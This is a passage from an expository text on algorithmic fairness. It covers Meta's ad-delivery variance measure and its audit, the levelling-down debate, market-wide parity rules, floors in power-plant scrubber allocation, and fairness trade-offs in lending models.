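Prices can have the same effect. *Parity in Markets* (Peysakhovich, Kroer and Usunier, 2022) cites a study of ads for science and engineering jobs, which found that younger women cost more to reach because many advertisers want to reach them. Software that looks for the cheapest views will therefore show a job ad to more men, even if it uses no assumptions about who wants the job.

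### The measure

The settlement compares two shares for each group. The delivered share is the group's share of the ad's views. The eligible share is the group's share of all the ads, from any advertiser, that the ad's possible audience saw in the previous 30 days. The variance, which is not the variance of statistics, is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

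Suppose men and women each have an eligible share of 50 percent, but men get 40 percent of an ad's views and women 60 percent. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so a tenth of the views would have to move from women to men to match the eligible shares. The agreement calls this measure the Earth Mover's Distance. It comes from optimal transport, as does the barycentre.

The reference pool consists of ad views, so people who see more ads count for more. If 100 men saw 300 ads each last month and 100 women saw 200 each, the men's eligible share is 60 percent. An ad that got 60 percent of its views from men would have no variance, even though half the audience is women.

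A limit on variance also protects small groups less than large ones. If a group's eligible share is 10 percent and it sees none of an ad, the variance can be just 10 percent. That ad would meet the looser of the agreement's two limits, which is 10 percent, but a four-fifths test would flag it.

The agreement sets the percentage of ads, called coverage, whose variance must be at most 10 percent, and a lower percentage whose variance must be at most 5 percent, so some ads may exceed both limits. The Justice Department (2023) gave the court a schedule that became stricter during the first year. The next table shows the targets for ads with more than 1,000 views. The final targets for all ads with at least 300 views were slightly lower.

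| Variance | Target, April 2023 | Result, first report | Target from December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The results come from Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid and that the Justice Department accepted as outside reviewer. For its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), Guidehouse recalculated the figures from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and its answers matched Meta's exactly. It also tested the calculation on invented data. This is good evidence that Meta did the arithmetic correctly but weaker evidence that the totals were right, because Guidehouse ran no ads of its own. Guidehouse also received no information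 about what the ads cost.

### How the system changes the bids

Once enough people have seen an ad, the system estimates each group's share of the views. Users report their own sex. Meta estimates race from a person's surname and the racial make-up of their area, and assigns the person to a group when the probability reaches 50 percent. Meta then adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

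If the shares are off target, the system multiplies the bids for some users by a number above or below 1. Suppose a housing advertiser bids 50 cents per click, a user has a 2 percent chance of clicking, and the quality score adds half a cent. The ad's total value is 1.5 cents, so it loses to a rival ad worth 1.6 cents. If the system raises the bid by a fifth, to 60 cents, the total becomes 1.7 cents and the housing ad wins.

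The multiplier resembles a bonus that Meta can change during the contest, but the software that sets it does not receive the user's race or sex. It uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance to predict whether a higher or lower bid would reduce the gap. Two members of the same group can therefore get different adjustments, which neither the users nor the advertiser can see.

Meta launched the system for US housing ads in January 2023 and extended it to job and credit ads that October, according to the company's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). The settlement required it only for housing.

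### Running the same ad twice

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system by buying ads. They ran each ad twice, labelling one copy as a housing ad, which switches the system on. Advertisers must label real housing ads, so the team used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. With three audiences for each ad, and separate tests for race and sex, they ran 36 pairs. Each ad had a budget of $20, ran for a day and got about 1,500 views on average.

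The researchers built the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which list race and sex. Each audience had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta reports where an ad's viewers live but not their race, so for the race tests the researchers included only Black voters from some media markets and only white voters from the others. They counted views in the first group of markets as views by Black people. Earlier audits repeated their tests with the markets swapped and got similar results, so the researchers skipped that step to save money.

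The two copies of an ad went to different audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other. Competition from other advertisers could therefore explain some of the difference within any one pair, so the averages are more reliable than single pairs.

An outsider also can't see the eligible shares. The researchers estimated them as the average delivered shares of all the ads with the system on, which were 42 percent Black and 45 percent male, with the rest white and female. This is partly circular, because ads tend to be close to their own average. But the baseline is probably about right, because Meta had matched more of the white voters and more of the women on the lists to accounts, and the researchers' estimate of the matched audiences gave almost the same shares (43 percent Black and 45 percent male).

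The system did what the settlement required. Without it, the variance exceeded 10 percent in all 18 race pairs. With it, the variance was below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. The variance for sex needed less correction because it was already under 5 percent in 15 of 18 pairs.

However, the ads with the system on reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average and cost 12 percent more per person reached. These are nearly the same finding, since the budgets were fixed.

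The researchers looked at the hair ad group by group because without the system it went mostly to Black women. In all three comparisons of men with women and one of the three comparisons of Black with white users, both groups saw the ad less when the system was on. In another race comparison, one group lost many views and the other didn't gain a similar number.

With a fixed budget, spending less on one group should free money for the other. Reach can fall for both groups only if people become more expensive to advertise to, the ad goes to the same people more often, or some of the money goes unspent. Imana and colleagues attribute the losses to higher prices, but they couldn't examine the bids to confirm this. Six small tests of one ad are also too few to estimate how often both groups lose reach across the platform's millions of ads.

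The voluntary extension to job and credit ads worked less well. When the researchers labelled the hair ad as a job or credit ad, 55 to 60 percent of its viewers were Black, compared with 43 to 44 percent under the housing label and 60 to 65 percent with no label. The variance stayed above 10 percent. Meta had published no targets for these categories, so it broke no promise, but an advertiser might reasonably have expected the same protection.

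### What the agreement allowed

The researchers also examined the terms, which count views even though a person looking for a home needs to see an ad only once or twice. If 100 men see an ad once each and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance is zero. The researchers would instead count the people reached in each group.

Coverage also gives an ad with 1,000 views the same weight as one with a million. Since 19 percent of ads may exceed the 10 percent limit for race, Meta could exempt the largest ones. The researchers estimated the effect using about 33,000 political ads from 2024, which had 1.3 billion views in total. Exempting a random 19 percent of these ads would leave out 19 percent of the views, while exempting the largest 19 percent would leave out 79 percent. Under the 5 percent limit, which 39 percent of ads may exceed, exempting the largest would leave out 90 percent of the views.

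The calculation assumes that housing ads vary in size about as much as political ads do, and nothing in the audit suggests that Meta actually favoured small ads. The researchers recommend separate coverage targets for small and large advertisers, which would resolve the question with little effort.

Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide from the advocacy group Upturn based on the audit, points out that the system covers only race and sex, each separately. It leaves out disability and national origin, which the Fair Housing Act also protects. An ad that went only to white women and Black men, in equal numbers, could have zero variance on both measures even though no Black woman saw it.

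The agreement doesn't stop the total number of views from falling. If women get 600 views and men 400, and the target is equal shares, Meta could bring the variance to zero by moving 100 views from women to men or by deleting 200 of the women's views.

### Levelling down

Deleting the women's views would be levelling down, which closes a gap by taking from one group without giving to the other. The philosopher Derek Parfit stated the classic objection to it in a 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?* If inequality is bad in itself, then in a world where some people are blind, blinding everyone else would be an improvement in one way. This would help nobody, and Parfit noted that many people find the conclusion absurd. He described an alternative, the priority view, which holds that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are and that the gap itself doesn't matter. The sum of logarithms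 that Bachmat and Livni Navon proposed for medical appointments works this way, so it never favours levelling down.

Egalitarians such as Larry Temkin reply that equality is one value among several. Blinding everyone would be better in one respect but far worse overall, so someone who cares about equality has no reason to recommend it. Temkin also rejects the objection's assumption that a situation can't be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. Many people think it is bad for the wicked to be happier than the good, even when no one would gain from a change.

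Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell applied the objection to machine learning in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They argue that the field usually defines fairness as a small gap between groups, and that its methods often close the gap by making the system worse for the better-served group or for everyone. For example, if a screening tool finds 90 percent of cancers in one group and 70 percent in another, missing more cancers in the first group would make the rates equal. The three would instead require a minimum rate for every group, so that the tool has to improve for any group below that minimum.

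Temkin's reply is a reasonable defence of equality as a value, but it gives little support to such a tool. Anyone who accepts his reply still has to weigh the equality gained against the cancers missed, and a measure of the gap alone leaves out the missed cancers.

Housing ads are a harder case than cancer screening, because flats are scarce. Suppose 60 women and 40 men see an ad for one flat, and every viewer is equally likely to get it. If the platform shows the ad to only 40 women instead, the men's combined chance rises from 40 to 50 percent, although no more men have seen it. Levelling down the views has transferred some of the women's chance of getting the flat to the men. If the ad were for a mortgage from a bank that lends to everyone who qualifies, the same cut would help no one. The audit measured views, so we can't tell from it how much of the loss was a transfer and how much helped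 no one.

### Splitting the budget instead

To test whether the lost reach was avoidable, Imana and colleagues tried a simpler method. They divided the $20 into four $5 campaigns, for white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system. They again ran 36 comparisons, and in the vast majority the split campaigns reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person. They charted the results but did not report an average gain.

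Spending the same amount on each group doesn't guarantee equal views. Suppose it costs $10 to reach 1,000 people in group A and $20 to reach 1,000 in group B. Spending $10 on each group then reaches 1,000 people in A and 500 in B, while the same $20 could reach about 667 in each. In this example, equal spending reaches fewer people in group B than equal reach would, but more people in total (1,500 instead of about 1,333). Equal spending does prevent the software from putting most of the money into one group.

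Most advertisers couldn't set a separate budget for each race themselves, because they don't know the race of their audience and Meta doesn't let them target housing ads by sex, age or zip code. Meta could do it for them with the race estimates it already makes. But separate budgets would be more openly race-based than a bidding system that never receives an individual's race, and might be harder to defend in court.

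The researchers also suggest keeping Meta's system but adding a rule that an ad's total views must not fall. That rule would prevent the deletion of women's views in the earlier example. Another option they suggest is changing how the auction sets prices so that Meta bears part of the cost. They cite simulations by Joachim Baumann and colleagues in which fairness rules for ads could level down unless the platform shared the cost.

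### Parity across a whole market

These experiments changed a few ads while the rest of the market stayed the same. Peysakhovich, Kroer and Usunier study what happens when the rules affect prices and many advertisers react. In their model, advertisers with fixed budgets buy the user attention that gives them the most value for their money, and prices adjust until demand matches supply. Advertisers can also keep money they don't want to spend.

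The platform enforces a fairness rule by taxing or subsidising some ad prices. The right tax or subsidy is the Lagrange multiplier on the rule, just as the bonus in the school example was the multiplier on the minimum share. If an advertiser must show its ad equally to two groups, it pays a tax on views in the group it would otherwise favour and gets a subsidy on views in the other.

Peysakhovich and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind can leave the disadvantaged group with fewer views than before, for example because advertisers leave. Suppose 1,000 views cost $3 in group A and $1 in group B, and that other buyers keep these prices steady.

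| | Views in group A | Views in group B |
|---|---|---|
| First advertiser, $240, no rule | 80,000 | 0 |
| Second advertiser, $70, no rule | 0 | 70,000 |
| First advertiser, equal views required | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Second advertiser, equal views required | 0 | 0 |

Under the rule, buying 1,000 views in each group costs $4 in total. The first advertiser finds this worthwhile and buys 60,000 views in each. The second values 1,000 views at $1.50 in group B and $1 in group A, or $2.50 for the pair, so it stops advertising. Group B's total falls from 70,000 to 60,000 views, although the rule was meant to help that group. Its members now see ads only from the first advertiser, which had not wanted to reach them.

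The same problem can arise when the rule protects advertisers instead of viewers. If the buyers are job seekers competing for recruiters' attention, requiring each recruiter to see both groups equally can make the disadvantaged group worse off.

A floor, which requires a minimum number of views of certain ads among certain users, is simpler to run because it needs only one subsidy, the same for every advertiser it covers. The subsidy can still hurt some of the advertisers that receive it, presumably because they bid up the price for one another. In the extreme case, where the platform subsidises every purchase by the same amount, prices rise by exactly that amount and nothing else changes.

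### After June 2026

The agreement and the court's power to enforce it were due to end on June 27, 2026. After that date, the agreement does not require Meta to run the system. The government's promise not to sue over the same allegations lapsed on the same day, but a new federal case seems unlikely while agencies are under orders not to enforce disparate-impact law.

Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced what happened next. The department's page on the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, lists five reviewer reports, the last of them revised in December 2024. Meta has not updated its page about the system since December 2023. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company policies, recorded only menu edits to Meta's help page on special ad categories between June 28 and August 1, and the page still covered housing, employment and financial products.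 This suggests that advertisers still had to label these ads, but it doesn't show whether the label still changed the bids.

The audit used only tools that Meta offers to every advertiser, so anyone with an advertising account could run it. The ads in its 36 pairs had a combined budget of $1,440.

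## Pollution controls and loans: a floor under the better-off group

Meta's agreement let the total views of an ad fall while the groups' shares evened out, and the researchers who audited it suggested forbidding such a fall. A rule of this kind is a floor, which says that a group's benefit must not drop below a stated baseline. If W₀(A) is group A's benefit at the baseline and W(A) its benefit under the new rule, the floor is

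W(A) ≥ W₀(A)

In the first school example, group A could lose up to a fraction δ of its summed score, and a floor sets δ to zero.

### When the budget is fixed, and when it can grow

In the school with four places, group A has three places and a total score of 270. Every swap lowers that total, so the floor keeps group B from getting even a second place.

The same thing happens whenever the baseline already has the best total, T₀, that the budget allows. If A keeps at least W₀(A), then B gets at most T₀ − W₀(A), which is what B had before. This also holds if the planner gives extra weight to one group's benefit, as long as the baseline is the best option under the same weights.

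With a floor, therefore, B can gain only if the baseline was wasteful or the budget grows. If the school adds a fifth place and gives it to B's applicant with 75, A keeps its 270 and B's sum rises from 82 to 157. But this depends on whether the baseline is set with four places or five. If the school had filled five places by score alone, A would have had four of them, with a sum of 350. A floor of 350 would again rule out giving the fifth place to B.

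### Choosing which power plants to clean

Kim, Nethery and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference*, studied a floor under the better-off group when the budget could grow. Coal-fired power plants emit sulphur dioxide, which forms fine particles that shorten people's lives. Scrubbers remove at least 90 percent of the gas from a plant's emissions. The researchers asked which of 459 US plants should get one.

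They calculated death rates for 35,036 zip codes from the 2005 records of 2.2 million people on Medicare, the public health insurance that mainly covers Americans over 65. They estimated that scrubbers at all 459 plants would cost about $48.8 billion, and they expressed each budget as a percentage of that sum. The poorer group was the quarter of zip codes where the largest share of Medicare members also qualified for Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The other zip codes formed the less poor group.

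Wind carries the smoke from one plant to many communities, some of them far away. A weather-based model gave the strength of the connection, Hᵢⱼ, between each zip code i and each plant j. With Aⱼ equal to 1 if plant j has a scrubber and 0 if not, a zip code's exposure to scrubbers is

(1/459) × Σ HᵢⱼAⱼ, summed over all plants

The researchers assumed that deaths change in proportion to this exposure, at a rate that depends on the area's characteristics. The scrubbers' effects therefore add together, so the researchers could estimate separately what each scrubber would do for poorer and less poor areas. They estimated that 99 percent of the scrubbers would reduce deaths, but that the less poor areas would gain more.

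A school can give a place to a member of group B, but a scrubber helps everyone downwind of the plant. To favor poor people, the planner has to pick plants whose smoke drifts more towards them. Kim and colleagues' program picks the plants that minimize the gap between the two groups' benefits while keeping the cost within the budget. The policy must also be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would help one group more without helping the other less.

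A small invented example shows how the program works. Four plants cost the same to equip, and the numbers are deaths avoided.

| Plant | Less poor areas | Poorer areas |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 4 |
| Q | 8 | 3 |
| R | 4 | 6 |
| S | 2 | 5 |

With money for two scrubbers, the program picks P and R, which avoid 14 deaths in one group and 10 in the other. Q and S have the smallest gap (10 and 8), but they avoid fewer deaths in both groups, so the program excludes them as not Pareto-optimal.

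| Policy | Plants | Less poor areas | Poorer areas | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two scrubbers, largest total | P, Q | 18 | 7 | 25 | 11 |
| Two scrubbers, smallest gap | P, R | 14 | 10 | 24 | 4 |
| Three scrubbers, smallest gap | P, R, S | 16 | 15 | 31 | 1 |
| Three scrubbers, smallest gap with a floor of 18 | P, Q, R | 22 | 13 | 35 | 9 |

The researchers connect Pareto optimality with the medical principle "first do no harm", but Pareto optimality only prevents waste. The equalising policy gives the less poor areas 14 instead of the 18 they would get if the planner avoided as many deaths as possible. A floor of 18 rules out every choice of two scrubbers except P and Q. With a third scrubber, the planner can meet the floor and the poorer areas do better than before, but the gap is 9 instead of 1. The floor also leaves the poorer areas worse off, since they would have got 15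 without it.

### What the floor cost

The real data followed the same pattern. At a given budget, the equalising policy produced a smaller gap than the benefit-maximising policy, but it avoided fewer deaths and gave the less poor areas less. Kim and colleagues then reran the program with a floor, which required the less poor areas to do at least as well as they would if the planner spent a 20 percent budget, about $9.8 billion, on avoiding as many deaths as possible.

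With this floor, the program could not find a fair policy until the budget reached 30 percent ($14.6 billion), and the gap was then larger than without the floor. At higher budgets the floor stopped making a difference. When the researchers raised the floor to what the less poor areas would get from a 50 percent budget, the budget had to be at least 60 percent ($29.3 billion), and the gap widened further.

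These figures probably overstate the cost of a floor. The program was bound to fail at a budget of exactly 20 percent, because the benefit-maximising policy already makes the best use of that budget and leaves no room for the poorer areas to gain. The researchers tested budgets in steps of ten percentage points, so they tried 30 percent next, but a budget only slightly above 20 percent might have allowed a small improvement. The extra $4.9 billion is therefore an upper estimate of the cost of starting to narrow the gap, and whoever pays for the scrubbers would bear it instead of the people in less poor areas.

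The study doesn't estimate the statistical uncertainty of its fair policies. It also assumes the costs are known, although a model predicted them for every plant that did not yet have a scrubber.

### A stricter rule that helps nobody

A lender, like a pollution regulator, doesn't have a fixed number of places to give out, so a fairness rule can take loans from one group without giving any to the other. Hu and Chen (2019) proved in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* that making such a rule stricter can leave both groups worse off.

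They studied support vector machines, a standard method that draws a boundary through the data and accepts everyone on one side. A person's score is their distance from the boundary, positive if accepted and negative if not. The fairness rule limits the correlation between scores and group membership. With two groups, this amounts to limiting the gap between their average scores. But a group's benefit is the share of its members who are accepted, and that share can fall while the gap in averages shrinks. Here is a made-up case with three people in each group.

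| Rule | Group A's scores | Group B's scores | Gap in averages | Accepted from A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 3, 1, −1 | 1, −1, −3 | 2 | 2 and 1 |
| Stricter | 1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, −1 | 0.67 | 1 and 0 |

A real program would set these scores by finding the boundary with the smallest error within the limit, not arbitrarily. Hu and Chen traced how that boundary moves as the limit tightens and found that the error never falls. Over some ranges nobody's result changes, so the institution loses accuracy and no applicant gains. At certain points someone crosses the boundary, and some of these crossings take an acceptance from one group without adding one to the other. Always preferring the stricter rule will therefore sometimes lead to an outcome that is worse for the institution and both groups.

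The researchers also ran the method on US census records, with men and women as the groups, and found that acceptance rates went up and down as the limit tightened. The problem therefore occurs in real data. But the model was predicting people's incomes, so the result is only weak evidence of how often a lender would run into the problem.

Both groups can also lose for the simpler reason that acceptance is not always good for the person accepted. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cancer drug with serious side effects. An untreated patient loses 0.4 years of healthy life, a treated patient with side effects loses 0.8, and a treated patient without them loses nothing. If p is the chance of avoiding side effects, a treated patient loses 0.8 × (1 − p) years on average, so treatment is worthwhile only if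 p is above 0.5.

Suppose the hospital treats exactly those patients, and fewer minority patients qualify because side effects are more common among them. To equalise treatment rates, the hospital could treat a minority patient with a p of 0.4, who would lose 0.48 years on average instead of 0.4. It could also turn away a majority patient with a p of 0.6, who would lose 0.4 years on average instead of 0.32. Either change narrows the gap by harming a patient.

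### Raising the worst-off group or closing the gap

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, compare two aims that a lender might adopt. An egalitarian lender tries to shrink the difference between two groups' rejection rates. A Rawlsian lender (after John Rawls) tries to lower whichever rate is higher. In both cases the lender sets a separate cutoff for each group and minimises

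(1 − λ) × the lender's loss + λ × unfairness

where unfairness is either the difference between the rejection rates or the higher of the two. The weight λ runs from 0, when the lender cares only about its own loss, to 1.

A Rawlsian lender provably never raises either group's cutoff as λ increases. An egalitarian lender never raises the disadvantaged group's cutoff but may raise the other group's.

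In one of the paper's experiments, a lender earns 1 from a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, so it breaks even on an applicant with a 5 in 6 chance of repaying. Rejecting an applicant just above that point costs the lender almost nothing. If the applicant belongs to the better-off group, the rejection narrows the gap between the two groups' rejection rates, so an egalitarian lender can look fairer at little cost. A Rawlsian lender has no reason to reject the applicant, because doing so doesn't lower the higher of the two rates. Under the Rawlsian aim, therefore, neither group's acceptance rate drops below what the lender would choose with no fairness rule.

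This protection depends on the lender being free to make more loans. If the number of loans were fixed, the worse-off group could gain only if the better-off group lost, and both aims would lead to equal rates.

### Loans that change the borrowers

The extra loans cost the lender money at first, but they also change who applies next time. In the paper's model, a borrower's credit score rises after repaying and falls after defaulting. A borrower just below the break-even point who repays becomes a profitable customer. One who defaults drops further below the cutoff, and the lender refuses the next application.

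Valdrighi and colleagues prove that if accepting a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point makes that person less costly to the lender, on average, than rejecting them would, a Rawlsian lender should not set the weight λ at or near zero. Some higher weight will be at least as good for both the lender and the worst-off group once scores have changed, and better for one of them. For an egalitarian lender, the result also requires that the gain on the disadvantaged group outweighs the loss on the other, and that the groups do not swap places.

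They tested this with US credit scores that the Federal Reserve published in 2007, simulating 500,000 applicants, 88 percent of them white and 12 percent Black. Applicants lost 150 points for a default and 50 for a refusal. The lender's most profitable cutoff for Black applicants was about 655. The next table shows the smallest weight worth choosing if the lender is Rawlsian.

| Points gained by repaying | Smallest λ worth choosing | Cutoff for Black applicants at that λ |
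|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

The cutoff for white applicants did not change in any of the three cases. With repayment worth 75 points, an egalitarian lender raised the white cutoff from about 600 to 700 when λ was near 0.4. Its later losses were lowest with no fairness weight, because white applicants were the large majority and the higher cutoff turned away profitable ones.

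The point changes are assumptions, and the model covers only one round of lending. The lender's gain is also easier to show than the borrowers'. When repaying adds 37.5 points, a borrower's score rises on average only if the chance of repaying is above 80 percent. A borrower with a 70 percent chance loses about 19 points on average, which is better than a refusal only under the assumption that a refusal lowers the score by 50 points.

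The researchers found a worse case when they judged the lender by the accuracy of its decisions instead of its profit. When scores could only fall, accuracy improved as λ rose, because borrowers defaulted, became less creditworthy, and were then correctly rejected. A floor on acceptance rates would not have protected these borrowers, since the loans themselves harmed them.

### Equal benefits with no group worse off

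Baumann and colleagues propose combining equality with a floor. Expected benefits should be equal across groups, provided that no group ends up below the level it would have without any fairness rule:

W(A) = W(B), with W(A) ≥ W₀(A) and W(B) ≥ W₀(B)

(The paper's sentence says that no group may be "better off" than without the rule, but only "worse off" has the effect it describes, which is to make levelling down impossible.)

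If both parts hold, the worse-off group has to rise to the other group's starting level. In the school, equal selection rates on these terms require the fifth place. When there is no money for this, both parts can't be met. Kim and colleagues in effect relax equality, keeping the floor and accepting the smallest gap still available.

A designer can also set the floor at a stated level, like the minimum rates that *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* recommends, instead of at what a group already has. In the example with four plants, a minimum of 10 avoided deaths for each group would rule out the pair P and Q, which gives the poorer areas only 7, and allow P and R. The less poor areas would then get 14 instead of 18, a transfer that a floor at their old level would forbid. However, the minimum has to apply to each group's own level. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024)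 warns that a rule equalising the share of each group that reaches some threshold can be met by lowering the share in every group.

### Is the baseline fair?

The main objection to a floor is that it entitles a group to keep whatever it has at the baseline, even if that baseline came about unfairly. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that credit scores and repayment records may reflect structural inequality, and that their analysis takes them as given. Their baseline is the lender's most profitable rule, which required about 55 more points from Black applicants than from white ones. The repayment rates behind such a rule may also partly result from past rules. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who choose their behavior in response to the rewards and penalties a system attaches to its decisions, so a group's record depends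 on how the system treats it.

The pollution study suggests how much keeping an existing allocation can raise the budget a program needs. When the program could place scrubbers as if none existed, it found a fair policy with a budget of 12 percent, which would also have covered the scrubbers in place in 2005. When it had to keep those scrubbers, it found no new policy until the budget reached 30 percent. The researchers treat the first case as a thought experiment because removing working scrubbers would probably be infeasible and might be unethical.

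That judgement suggests one reply to the objection. The people who would lose clean air did not decide where the scrubbers went, and some of them are poor, since the study classified zip codes, not individuals. Someone can support protecting them and still think the baseline was unjust, as long as a public budget or a company pays to correct it. The reply is weaker for the school with four places, where no such budget exists and the floor only preserves group A's three places.

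Hu and Chen's argument relies on the principle that a change is bad if it leaves every party worse off. They concede that the principle has faults and that there are reasons to limit inequality that a count of each group's benefits leaves out. Someone with such a reason could accept some loss to the better-off group even when the other group gains nothing, which a floor rules out by design.

Another reply is to correct the baseline before setting the floor. In the version of the school where the test gave members of group B only 85 percent of their true scores, accurate scoring would have given A two places, with scores summing to 185. A floor at 185 allows B a second place but not a third. The school must estimate the test's error to set this floor. If B's scores were in fact accurate, the correct floor would be 270, and giving B a second place would put A below it.
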